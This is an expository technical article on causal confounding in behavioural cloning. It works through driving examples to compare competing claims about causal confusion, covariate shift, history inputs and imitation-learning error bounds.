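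The exact tie at 0.50 depends on the chosen numbers, but the distortion does not. Changing only how strongly the last action affects speed changes the observed probabilities but not the interventional ones.

| Chance the car is slow after braking / after not braking | Observed braking, slow | Observed braking, fast | Braking if someone sets the speed to slow / fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.65 |
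| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.65 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.65 |

In the first row, braking has no effect on speed, so the arrow aₜ₋₁ → sₜ and the backdoor path are gone. In the last row, the driver brakes more often in the recordings when the car is slow, even though higher speed makes the driver more likely to brake.

When the policy also receives the last action, it learns the four separate rates in the table of counts. Among slow moments that followed braking, the recorded rate is 0.6, and setting the speed to slow after the driver has braked would also give 0.6. The two rates also match in the other three cases. For this driver, then, confounding arises only when history is left out.

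The adjusted figure of 0.35 would not make a good policy either. It is correct for the average effect of speed, but at low speed this driver brakes with probability 0.6 or 0.1, depending on the last action. An analyst can average over the past to estimate the effect of speed, but a policy meant to imitate the driver has to condition on the last action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus* describes an equivalent form of Rule 2 that adds a switch to the graph, with an arrow into the treatment, which here is the speed. When the switch is off, the speed arises in the usual way, and when it is on, the experimenter sets the speed. Treatment and outcome are unconfounded if, once we know the speed, knowing the switch's position doesn't help us predict the action. For the driver with the habit, it does help, because the probability of braking at low speed is 0.50 with the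 switch off and 0.35 with it on. The speed is a collider on the path switch → sₜ ← aₜ₋₁ → aₜ, so conditioning on it opens the path. Also conditioning on the last action closes the path.

### The general result

The two kinds of expert are special cases of one result, which covers any number of past states and actions. Let x be the values of all the policy's inputs, and suppose that

- the inputs include every direct cause of the expert's action,
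- the inputs include no effect of that action, and
- the noise in the action is independent of the noise in every other variable.

Then P(aₜ | do(x)) = P(aₜ | x).

To prove it, we can split the inputs into the direct causes of the expert's action, c, and the rest, r. The action is f(c, e), where e is the noise. If someone sets all the inputs, the probability of an action a is the probability that f(c, e) = a. In the recordings, the probability of a given the same inputs is the probability that f(c, e) = a among moments with those values of c and r. None of the inputs is an effect of the action, so e didn't affect them. They are therefore independent of e, and selecting moments by their values doesn't change how e is distributed, so the two probabilities are equal.

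The graph leads to the same conclusion. Once the arrows out of every input are deleted, no arrow into aₜ remains, because the inputs include all its direct causes. Any path from aₜ to an input must therefore begin with an arrow out of aₜ. Since none of the inputs is an effect of aₜ, the path must also contain a collider, which is a later variable that nobody has conditioned on. The collider blocks the path, so Rule 2 gives the equality.

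Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, prove a closely related theorem, "Imitation by Direct Parents". They study the result of the action, such as whether the car arrives safely, and assume it is unrecorded. They show that if the policy's inputs include every direct cause of the expert's action, and no hidden variable affects both the action and something else in the graph, a policy that copies the expert's conditional probabilities produces the same distribution of results as the expert. They present this as a causal justification for behavioural cloning.

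Their theorem concerns a single decision, while a drive consists of many. The extension follows from writing the probability of a whole recording as a product:

P(s₁) × P(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂) × …

The state factors describe the car and the road, and the action factors describe the driver. Replacing the driver with a policy replaces only the action factors. If each new factor equals the old one, the product doesn't change, so the policy's drives have the same distribution as the driver's, including the same crash rate. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a two-decision example in which cloning achieves the expert's performance when there is no unobserved confounding. Spencer and colleagues state that when all variables are observed and the demonstrations have full support, behavioural cloning is consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches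 the expert's true behaviour as the data grow.

The product argument also assumes modularity for experts, which means that the probability of a variable given its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system. In *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl prove that this local condition, together with the usual independence conditions, is equivalent to the rule that an intervention removes only the factors of the variables it sets. They also point out that controlled experiments can test such assumptions.

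For a driver, modularity means that the probability of braking, given the same scene and past, is the same whether that past arose naturally or an experimenter arranged it. This could fail for the driver who tends to stay on the same pedal. Suppose an instructor with a second set of pedals presses the brake, and the learner, who had meant to accelerate, shows no tendency to keep braking. Then the learner's intention persists rather than the pedal position, so the arrow aₜ₋₁ → aₜ would be wrong, and the intention would be a hidden cause of both actions.

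*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* classifies an expert as non-Markovian if they remember a summary of past observations, for example to keep track of time. If the recorded past fully determines that summary, the complete record can replace it, and the general result applies. But if the expert sometimes misremembers and the same mistake affects several actions, the memory is also a hidden cause.

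### History that the expert ignores

A designer may not know whether an expert uses history and may include it as a precaution. The proof shows what this does to the true probabilities. The extra inputs belong to r, and r drops out:

P(aₜ | c, r) = P(aₜ | c)

Suppose that a Markov driver brakes with probability 0.35 when the car is slow and 0.65 when it is fast, with the same link between braking and speed as before. By itself, the last action predicts the next one. The probability of braking is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.41 after braking and 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.59 after not braking. Once we know the speed, the association disappears. The driver brakes in about 140 of 400 slow moments that followed braking and about 35 of 100 slow moments that did not, or 35% of each group. With unlimited data, a flexible enough policy would learn to give the last action no weight.

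*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) classifies variables by what happens when an analyst adjusts for them. One case is a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. For a Markov driver, the last action is such a variable, because it affects the next action only through the current state, which is the treatment here. Adjusting for it introduces no bias, but with limited data it can make the estimate of the treatment's effect less precise.

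The braking rates show a simple version of this drawback. A policy that uses only speed estimates the braking rate at low speed from 500 moments, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A policy that treats the two pasts separately has only 100 moments for the rarer past, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. This kind of error shrinks as the recordings grow, so it is not confounding. A confounding error, like the gap between 0.50 and 0.35 in the speed example, would remain even in an infinitely long recording.

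Cinelli and colleagues also warn against adjusting for colliders recorded before the treatment, like last year's scan in the drug example. Past inputs can't create bias in this way if the policy already conditions on every direct cause of the action. Any path they opened would have to enter aₜ through one of those causes, and conditioning on that cause blocks it. If a direct cause is missing, past inputs can create this bias.

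### Windows shorter than the expert's memory

Even when the whole past is recorded, most policies with history receive only a window, a fixed number of recent steps. Mark and colleagues, for instance, define the history as the current observation and the k before it. *VPWEM* (2026) notes that the best policy for a robot with partial information depends on the full history, while existing methods often cut it to a fixed length. *Chronos* (2026) states that cutting the history is safe when the window is sufficient for the expert's decision. This condition fails if two pasts can lead to the same window and the expert would act differently after each.

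If the driver's memory is longer than the window, the inputs omit at least one direct cause of the action, so the general result doesn't apply.

A three-step version of the speed example shows the consequences. The driver brakes half the time at the first step, then repeats the first action with probability 0.8 at the second. The car's speed at the third step depends on the second action, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The driver's third action depends on the current speed and the first action, with the same four rates as before, but not directly on the second action.

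The policy's window covers the current speed and the second action. When the car is slow and the second action was "brake", the first was also "brake" with probability 0.8, so the recorded rate of braking is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. When the car is slow and the second action was "not brake", the rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. The policy therefore learns to rely heavily on the second action. But if an experimenter sets both the speed and the second action, the first action is "brake" half the time and the driver brakes with probability 0.35, whichever second action was set. The second action predicts braking in the recorded data only because it is correlated with the first. With the first action added to the inputs, the rate is 0.6 if that action was "brake" and 0.1 if it was not, and the second action makes no difference.

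This problem appears only in the joint comparison. If the experimenter sets only the speed, after the driver has freely chosen the second action, the driver brakes with probability 0.50 or 0.20, as in the recordings. The probabilities match because the backdoor path from speed to the third action runs through the second action, which is already an input to the policy.

More generally, conditioning on all direct causes of the treatment blocks every backdoor path, as Pearl notes, because each such path begins with an arrow from one of those causes. If the next state depends only on the last state and action, one full step of history is enough to remove confounding between the current state and the expert's action, however far back the expert remembers. That step is not enough to remove confounding between the history inputs themselves and the action.

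Remedies include a longer window and a summary of the past that contains the information the expert uses. If a driver is waiting for a pedestrian who stepped behind a van ten seconds ago, a single input that marks the hidden pedestrian can replace ten seconds of video.

### Signals recorded after the action

The general result also requires that no input is an effect of the action. History meets this condition because an action can't change what came before it, but a data file may place a later measurement in the same row as the action. Zhang and colleagues exclude effects of the action from the policy's inputs by definition. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) does the same for a series of decisions by letting each decision use only variables that come before it in time.

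Take the Markov driver who brakes with probability 0.35 when slow and 0.65 when fast. Suppose each row of the recording includes a deceleration reading that the sensor took just after the driver acted, and that the reading matches the action 90% of the time. Among slow moments with a reading of "slowing down", the driver braked with probability

(0.35 × 0.9) / (0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83

For fast moments, the figure is about 0.94. The apparent effect of speed shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 11 because the reading is already a strong predictor of the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues describe this bias, in which controlling for an effect of the outcome distorts the estimated effect of the treatment unless the treatment has no effect.

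If an experimenter set the speed to slow and forced the sensor to register "slowing down", the driver would brake with probability 0.35. The observed probability given the same speed and reading is 0.83, so the joint comparison fails by a wide margin. Setting only the speed and then observing the reading also gives 0.83, so that comparison doesn't reveal the problem. The backdoor criterion does, because it forbids adjusting for descendants of the treatment. The reading is a descendant of speed because speed affects the action, which affects the reading.

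The same sensor can supply history one step later, because the reading that followed the last action existed before the driver chose the current one. A measurement is ruled out only if the action could have changed it, and the time at which a value arrives does not always settle that. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* mentions laboratory tests and batches of sensor data that become available only after the expert has acted. The result of a blood sample taken before a doctor chose a treatment is not an effect of that choice, even if the laboratory reports it the next day. Including the result would not violate the condition on effects, but a policy making the same decision could not use it because it would not have arrived yet.

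## Is the past a confounder? The two claims compared

De Haan and colleagues call the past state and action a confounder, although their setting has no hidden variables. This appears to contradict the general result, but most of the contradiction disappears once we specify which pair of variables the past confounds.

### The argument for calling the past a confounder

De Haan and colleagues divide the current state X into features, such as the colour of the traffic light and the lamp on the dashboard. Some features affect the expert's action A, and the rest are "nuisance variables". Their argument has four steps.

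1. The previous state and action influence every feature of the current state. A nuisance variable can therefore correlate with the expert's action, because the same past also shaped the features that do cause the action.
2. A policy can exploit this correlation and still predict held-out actions well. When the policy takes over, its own actions become part of the past, and the correlation may change.
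3. We can model any such change in the states as an intervention on X. A policy that gets P(A | do(X)) right is therefore robust to the change.
4. Getting P(A | do(X)) right requires the correct causal graph, so the learner has to work out which features cause the action.

The fourth step depends on their Proposition 1, which compares the expert's true graph with a learner's graph. In both graphs, the past affects the features and some of the features affect the action. The learner's model is faithful if its probabilities contain no independence that its graph doesn't imply. If the model is faithful and matches the expert's on P(A | do(X)) for every state and action, then the two graphs are identical.

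In the proof, intervening on the whole state cuts every arrow from the past into the features, so a feature can remain associated with the action only through its own arrow to the action. Since the two models agree on the interventional probabilities, the same features are independent of the action in both. By faithfulness, these are exactly the features with no arrow to the action, so the graphs match.

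With two features, the traffic light and the lamp, there are four possible graphs, because each feature may or may not affect the action. Suppose the driver reacts only to the traffic light. The two graphs without an arrow from the traffic light can't reproduce the driver's behaviour. The graph with both arrows can also reproduce it if the lamp's arrow makes no difference to the probabilities, but the faithfulness assumption excludes that case.

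Proposition 1 therefore shows that a faithful model with the right interventional probabilities also has the right graph. It doesn't show that a learner must find the graph first, or that behavioural cloning would get the probabilities wrong.

De Haan and colleagues report that faithfulness fails in MountainCar, a benchmark task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car's position and speed follow exactly from the previous state and action. Once we know the past, knowing them adds no information about the expert's action, even though they cause it. This prevents a standard method from recovering the graph from recordings. The problem affects the reasoning behind Proposition 1 less, because that reasoning uses only the probabilities after an intervention has cut the link to the past.

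### The brake light in numbers

In the dashboard lamp example, suppose the traffic light is red half the time and keeps its color from one time step to the next with probability 0.9. A Markov driver brakes with probability 0.95 on red and 0.05 otherwise. The lamp is on if the driver braked at the previous time step and off otherwise.

When the lamp is on, the traffic light was red a moment ago with probability 0.95. It is therefore red now with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. In 2,000 recorded moments, we would expect these counts:

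| Traffic light now | Lamp | Moments | Driver brakes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | On | 860 | 817 (95%) |
| Red | Off | 140 | 133 (95%) |
| Not red | On | 140 | 7 (5%) |
| Not red | Off | 860 | 43 (5%) |

The driver brakes in 824 of the 1,000 moments with the lamp on, so P(brake | lamp on) = 0.824. With the lamp off, the figure is 0.176. If an experimenter controls the lamp with a separate switch, it no longer says anything about the traffic, and

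P(brake | do(lamp on)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

The lamp and the driver's action are therefore confounded. The backdoor path runs from the lamp to the previous action, back to the earlier traffic light, forward to the current traffic light and on to the current action. The earlier traffic light is a common cause, so de Haan and colleagues are right that the past confounds the lamp and the action. This is true even though the recordings include the past.

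But the policy also sees the current traffic light. On red, the driver brakes with probability 0.95 whether the lamp is on or off, and the same is true if an experimenter sets the lamp. Conditioning on the current traffic light blocks the backdoor path. The verdict therefore depends on what we count as the treatment and what we hold fixed:

| Treatment | Held fixed | Recorded probability of braking | Probability under intervention | Confounded? |
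|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | Nothing | 0.824 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Lamp on | Traffic light is red | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |
| Traffic light red | Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |
| Traffic light red and lamp on | Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |

The first step of de Haan and colleagues' argument is about the pair in the top row, a single feature and the action. The third step is about the pair in the bottom row, because the X in P(A | do(X)) is the whole state. They switch between the two pairs without saying so. Just after introducing P(A | do(X)), they illustrate it by setting only one feature, the brake light, which they say would give "a clear signal unobstructed by confounders".

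This shift matters because behavioural cloning estimates P(A | X), with all the features as inputs. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the expert responds only to features of the current state, so P(A | X) equals P(A | do(X)) wherever the recordings have data. A single feature's correlation with the action can be misleading, but a policy trained on all the features with unlimited data would learn to ignore the lamp.

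### The reply from Spencer and colleagues

Arun Venkatraman and Sanjiban Choudhury, two of Spencer's co-authors, first presented the reply in a workshop talk in 2020. In the abstract, Spencer and colleagues concluded that neither de Haan and colleagues' stated model nor their experiments contained causal confounding, so confounding could not explain the results. Each team thanked members of the other for feedback or discussions in its paper's acknowledgements.

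In the 2021 paper, Spencer and colleagues take the current state sₜ as the treatment and the expert's action aₜ as the outcome. They object that the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is "fully observed", and they quote the unconditional interventional criterion, P(aₜ | do(sₜ)) = P(aₜ | sₜ). Spencer and colleagues also report that they "failed to find true confounders as all variables are observed" in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. They conclude that the failures are not a causal issue and come from limited data, a model that cannot represent the expert, or both. They concede that a hidden confounder could cause poor performance even with unlimited data.

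Spencer and colleagues cite the criterion as Theorem 3.2.2 of a 2016 textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, but the equality is a definition of "unconfounded". It does not hold for every set of recorded variables, and whether it holds for a particular driver depends on the causal graph.

Their treatment is the whole state, as in the bottom row of the table. Their conclusion is correct for a Markov expert, but the reason they give does not support it. In the speed example, the recordings include the last action at every moment, yet speed and braking are still confounded for a policy that sees only the speed.

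Spencer and colleagues' formal model assumes a Markov expert, which chooses each action based on the current state alone. But their diagram also includes a direct arrow from the past action to the current one, to represent a policy that takes past actions as inputs. If the expert's current action also depends directly on its past action, we should expect the unconditional equality to fail.

A policy with history inputs needs the conditional or the joint equality instead. Both hold under the conditions of the general result, and a designer can meet those conditions by giving the policy the recorded past. So Spencer and colleagues are right that history inputs don't create confounding in this setting, but the equality they quote is not enough to show it.

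### When the lamp is worth following

Another case that is a problem for both arguments combines the lamp with the driver from the speed example, who tends to stay on the same pedal. At low speed, this driver brakes with probability 0.6 after braking and 0.1 after not braking. The policy receives the current state, which consists of the speed and the lamp, but it doesn't receive the last action as a separate input.

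When the car is slow and the lamp is on, the driver has just braked, so the recorded probability of braking again is 0.6. If an experimenter instead makes the car slow and switches the lamp on by hand, the driver had just braked in only half the cases, so the probability of braking is 0.35, as in the speed example. The whole current state and the action are therefore confounded, even though the recordings contain every variable.

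This case is also a counterexample to the third step of de Haan and colleagues' argument. When the policy drives, the lamp comes on because the policy braked, not because someone intervened on it. If the driver's habit depends on which pedal was last used, regardless of who pressed it, the driver would brake again with probability 0.6 in that situation. A policy that followed P(A | do(X)) would brake with probability 0.35 at low speed whether the lamp was on or off, so it would imitate this driver less well than a policy that relied on the lamp.

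The third step treats the change in states as if someone set the current state directly. When the policy runs, its earlier actions cause the change, and they change the history as well as the current state. This matters for an expert that uses history, because its response depends on both.

The lamp does not cause either driver's action. It adds nothing for the Markov driver once the policy sees the traffic light, but for the driver with the habit, it is the policy's only record of something that does cause the action. With the second driver, covering the lamp, as de Haan and colleagues do in their opening example, would remove information that the policy needs.

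### What each side gets right

De Haan and colleagues are right that the past can confound a single feature with the expert's action, and that the correlation between them is a poor guide to what the expert would do if the feature changed for some other reason. But their further claim, that this confounding affects the relation behavioural cloning estimates, does not hold for the Markov expert in their graph. A learner may still need help to find out which features matter, but not because of confounding.

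Causal confusion can occur without confounding, so showing that there is no confounder doesn't rule it out. De Haan and colleagues define it as a cloned policy failing by "misidentifying the causes of expert actions". A policy trained on few recordings could make this mistake with the lamp even though its inputs are unconfounded. The lamp and the traffic light differ in only 280 of the 2,000 moments in the example, and a policy can learn which of the two the driver follows only from those moments.

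The two teams also agree more than their titles suggest. De Haan and colleagues introduce causal confusion as an effect of distributional shift, where the policy meets a different mix of states from the one in the recordings. Spencer and colleagues call the failure "simply another manifestation of covariate shift". In both accounts, a policy relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions well in the recordings, and the policy's own actions then change how that feature behaves.

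Whether "covariate shift" is the right name depends on whether the inputs are confounded. The term applies only if the correct action for each input stays the same between training and use. Suppose a policy presses the brake at random, so that the lamp is independent of the traffic. A policy that sees both features should still brake with probability 0.95 when the light is red and the lamp is on. But for a policy that sees only the lamp, the expert's probability of braking when the lamp is on falls from 0.824 to 0.5. This policy faces more than covariate shift, because the correct response to the same input has changed.

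Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis therefore fits a policy whose inputs include everything the expert responds to. But the absence of confounding rules out only one cause of failure and doesn't establish their explanation. Attributing the failure to covariate shift, limited data or an unsuitable model requires separate evidence.

### How later papers use the word "confounder"

Later papers have used "confounder" for several different things. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses "observed confounders" for features, such as the brake light, that the policy can see and that correlate with the expert's action without causing it. It distinguishes these from unobserved confounders, such as honking that a driver hears but the car's sensors miss.

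Under Pearl's criteria, the past confounds the brake light with the action in the lamp example. The brake light is not itself a confounder, because it affects no other variable and so can't be a common cause. Pfrommer and colleagues' example graph includes a random "seed" that helps determine the starting conditions, and this seed fits the usual meaning of "confounder" better. They also call the seed confounding, so their paper uses the term both for the source of a misleading correlation and for the correlated feature.

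*GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look to steer a policy towards relevant features, goes further. It divides the factors behind an observation into causes of the correct decision and "confounding" variables, which include the state of the brake light. Under this definition, any irrelevant input that correlates with the action is a confounder, even if the policy's inputs pass the interventional criterion.

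Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, try to fit the original problem into a theory of hidden confounders. They acknowledge that de Haan and colleagues' setting has no explicit unobserved confounder, but suggest modelling the correlation as if there were one. In the driving case, this confounder would be the hazard that makes the expert brake, since the hazard affects both the brake and its indicator. They add that the earlier papers implicitly assumed such hidden confounders to be "embedded in the observations or outright observed".

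The hazard is a reasonable choice of confounder because it has the same role as the traffic light in the lamp example. But if the policy observes the hazard, then the hazard isn't hidden, and conditioning on it blocks the backdoor path. Calling it a hidden confounder wrongly suggests that more data couldn't solve the problem in this case.

Researchers still don't share a vocabulary for this dispute. In an appendix to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) list causal confusion and feedback-driven covariate shift among variations of one problem that researchers have studied "under different names". But the same appendix distinguishes between policies reaching situations that the demonstrations don't cover and unobserved variables making the recorded probability of an action differ from the one the policy should learn. Tagor and colleagues point out that giving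 some recorded states more weight in training can't correct the second problem, because the recorded probabilities themselves are wrong. So if one of the two names implies confounding, they aren't interchangeable, because the problems they describe need different remedies.

Guo and colleagues describe the disagreement more sharply, writing that Spencer and colleagues "even denied" causal confusion. Spencer and colleagues did reject that diagnosis, but they never denied that the policies fail. Guo and colleagues use "confounder" for an input that happens to predict the training target, such as the vehicle's speed or the previous action.

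Guo and colleagues also extend "causal confusion" to a new case, in which a small network is trained to correct a large robot policy by predicting the human operator's action minus the large policy's action. They prove that if the small network also receives the large policy's action as an input, its task becomes equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the correction network raised the success rate to 95% without this input, but lowered it to 40% when the input was included.

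Adding the extra input made the robot perform worse, even though the input is a term in the formula for the target and therefore a cause of it. Under Pearl's criteria, there is also no confounding between the inputs and the target if the robot's cameras and sensors capture everything else the operator responds to.

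## Why a policy with unconfounded inputs can still fail

If a policy's inputs include everything the expert responds to, the recordings contain the correct response to every input that occurs in them, as the general result for fully observed inputs showed. The policy can still fail because training may not find the correct response, or because mistakes that are rare in the recordings can become common once the policy is in control.

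### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a Markov driver brakes on red and presses the throttle on green. The traffic light changes every 50 time steps whatever the car does, and the driver reacts at once, so the driver's action changes once every 50 steps. The policy receives the colour of the light and the last action.

A rule that ignores the light and repeats the last action is right on 98% of the recorded steps. But if it takes over with the throttle pressed, it never brakes.

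| Light now | Last action | Expert's action | Copying rule's action | Share of recorded steps | Share when the copying rule drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Brake | Brake | Brake | 49% | 0% |
| Red | Throttle | Brake | Throttle | 1% | 50% |
| Green | Throttle | Throttle | Throttle | 49% | 50% |
| Green | Brake | Throttle | Brake | 1% | 0% |

The difference between the last two columns is the covariate shift. The expert's action in each row stays the same, but the copying rule's error rises from 2% to 50% because the second row grows from 1% of steps to 50%. Confounding does not cause this increase, since this driver would brake on red even if an experimenter had set both the light and the last action.

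Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs. The past action doesn't have to be a separate input, because two successive camera frames may be enough to show whether the car was braking.

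Spencer and colleagues call the underlying mechanism feedback and distinguish two channels. First, each action affects the next state, so any policy's actions can lead it into unfamiliar situations. Second, if a policy also receives its last action as input, one mistake can directly cause the next.

Mistakes can spread through this second channel even if the policy is not simply copying. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a calculation by Kääriäinen about a predictor that receives the previous output and has to produce the next. It errs with probability ε when the previous output is correct, but in use it receives its own. If there are two possible outputs, one slip can make every later answer wrong until a second slip reverses it. The probability of being wrong at step t is then

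(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ) / 2

If ε is 2%, we would expect the predictor to make one mistake in 50 recorded steps, but about 15 in 50 steps when it runs on its own output. Over 100 steps, the figures are 2 and 38.

### Three conditions for successful cloning

Behavioural cloning is consistent if the data are unlimited, the recordings have full support (they include every input combination the policy could meet), and the policy class (the set of rules the chosen network can represent) contains the expert. If any of these conditions fails, training can end at the copying rule or something close to it.

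With limited data, few recorded steps distinguish the driver's rule from the copying rule. In a recording of 1,000 steps, the two rules disagree on about 20. A network can fit those 20 by memorising incidental details, such as a tree beside the junction, and copy the previous action on the rest. Correlation strength also does not identify the inputs that matter. In the version of the MountainCar task to which de Haan and colleagues added the past action, that action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's current action, more than one of the two true causes (0.38 bits) and less than the other (0.71 bits).

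More data doesn't help if the support is incomplete. Suppose the light keeps its colour throughout each recording and the driver always obeys it. The second and fourth rows of the table disappear, and "brake if the light is red" and "brake if you braked a moment ago" fit every recorded step equally well, however long the recordings are. But if the policy fails to brake at one step on red, the first rule makes it brake at the next step, while the second makes it repeat the mistake.

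The absence of confounding does not help here. The driver would brake if an experimenter set the light to red and the last action to "throttle", so P(aₜ | do(x)) has a definite value. But P(aₜ | x) is undefined because that combination has zero probability in the recordings. In general, if the past determines an input's value in the recordings, we cannot learn the response to any other value from them.

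Whether missing input combinations matter depends on what fixed the input. In MountainCar, physics fixes the car's position and speed, and still does when the policy is in control, so the missing combinations never come up. But the link between the last light and the last action came from the driver's good behaviour, so the policy's first mistake breaks it.

The third condition can fail even when the recordings are unlimited and cover everything. Suppose the network is too simple to recognise the light reliably and misreads its colour in 5% of frames. In 10,000 recorded steps at which the last action was "throttle", the light is red at 200 and green at 9,800. The network reads 190 of the red steps correctly but misreads 490 of the green steps as red. A reading of red is therefore wrong in 490 of 680 cases, and the policy makes fewer errors on the recordings if it ignores the reading and repeats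 "throttle".

The same holds after braking, so the copying rule has the lowest error this network can achieve. Using the reading would lower that error only if the network misread fewer than 2% of frames. On the road, a policy that followed its reading would be wrong on 5% of steps, compared with 50% for the copying rule. Behavioural cloning would still select the copying rule because it has the lower error on the recordings.

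### How fast the cost can grow

Ross and colleagues prove limits on how much such mistakes can cost over a whole run. The bounds below use these symbols:

- T is the number of steps in a run.
- π is the learned policy, and π* is the expert.
- J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under π, where each step costs between 0 and 1.
- ε is the probability that π and π* choose different actions, averaged over the states in the table's last column. A state here includes everything the policy receives, including any history.
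- u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.
- C is the largest factor by which any state can be more common for the learner than for the expert at the same step.

| Situation | Bound | ε is an average over |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε | The expert's states |
| Training with expert queries | J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε | The learner's own states |
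| Behavioural cloning with a density ratio of at most C | J(π) ≤ J(π*) + min(TCuε, T²ε) | The expert's states |

The first bound comes from an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. If the learner and the expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events, they visit the same states until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most ε per step on average, so the probability that they ever disagree is at most Tε. After they disagree, the learner can lose at most 1 per step, or T over the run. Multiplying this loss by the probability of disagreement gives the bound, T²ε.

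In the second bound, ε is the learner's error rate on the states it reaches. Each of the T steps therefore has on average a probability ε of a wrong action, and each wrong action adds at most u to the cost. Spencer and colleagues prove the third bound, which follows from the second. If no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert, an error rate of ε on the expert's states means an error rate of at most Cε on the learner's.

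With 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the first bound allows an extra cost of 10 and the second, with u equal to 1, allows 0.1. But the two bounds average ε over different states, so a value measured for one can't be used in the other. The copying rule, for example, has an ε of 0.02 on the expert's states and 0.5 on its own.

Spencer and colleagues measure ε on the learner's states when they restate the first theorem, which obscures this difference. Their statement is still true, since u can't exceed T. But behavioural cloning minimises the error only on the expert's states, so Ross and colleagues' version is the one that applies.

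These are worst-case limits. Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the extra cost grows with T², but a particular policy may do much better.

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to control the error on the learner's own states. DAgger first trains a policy by ordinary cloning. It then runs the policy, has the expert label each visited state with the correct action, adds these pairs to the data, and trains again. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies meets a bound of the second kind plus a small constant, where ε is now the lowest error that any policy in the class achieves on all the collected states.

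The benefit depends on u, which is small if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. But if one mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be close to T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

Tagor and colleagues found that performance fell on longer tasks even when they chose the policy's inputs by a backdoor criterion for sequential decisions. Their cloned policy for an ant-like robot reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps. It reached 71.2% in a large maze, where they took about 700. There it followed the expert's route at first, then drifted into places the demonstrations did not cover and failed to recover.

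A simulated humanoid whose successful runs took more than 1,000 steps had a success rate of only 30.8% in the medium maze. The length of the runs may be one reason, but a humanoid is also harder to control, and both robots lacked a variable that the expert could see. In the large humanoid maze, the clone matched the expert, but the expert succeeded in only 7% of runs.

### Three regimes and a remedy

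Spencer and colleagues use these conditions to sort imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited data throughout.

- **Easy:** The policy class contains the expert. Cloning can drive ε to zero, so collecting more data with a flexible enough network solves the problem.
- **Goldilocks:** The class does not contain the expert, but the expert visits every state that the learner will visit, so C is finite. Some error is unavoidable, but the recordings show how to recover from it.
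- **Hard:** The class does not contain the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Avoiding growth with T² then requires further access to the expert, as in DAgger.

For the Goldilocks regime, they propose reweighting the recorded steps, which requires no further queries to the expert. The method runs the current policy in a simulator and estimates the ratio of how often the policy reaches each recorded state to how often the expert did. It multiplies the training loss at each state by this ratio, retrains the policy and repeats the process. If γ bounds the error in the estimated ratios and ε is the reweighted error, the extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ).

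In the traffic-light example, the second row would receive a weight of 50 when the copying rule drives. The rule's reweighted error would be 50%, the same as its error on the road, so training would now select the policy that follows an imperfect reading of the light.

However, reweighting can't supply a response for a state that the recordings lack. It is also fragile when data are limited, and Spencer and colleagues give limited data as one explanation for the failures. In a recording of 1,000 steps, the second row has only 10 steps, and after reweighting those 10 would carry half of the total weight.

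### Tests with and without the past action

These explanations lead to different predictions. If limited data are the problem, more demonstrations should reduce the harm from history. If the policy class is the problem, a different network should help. If the demonstrations don't cover the states the learner reaches, more of the same kind won't help, but asking the expert what to do in those states should. Confounding between the policy's inputs and the expert's action would leave an error in the recorded probabilities that neither more demonstrations nor a better network could remove.

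De Haan and colleagues compared policies with and without the past action on MountainCar, three Atari games, and Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward. In the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the past action in a corner of the screen. In the other two tasks, they added the past action to the list of inputs and gave the comparison policy random noise in its place. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical.

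All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, policies without the past action as an input earned rewards closer to the expert's. Policies with that input needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the past action had lower held-out loss but earned less reward.

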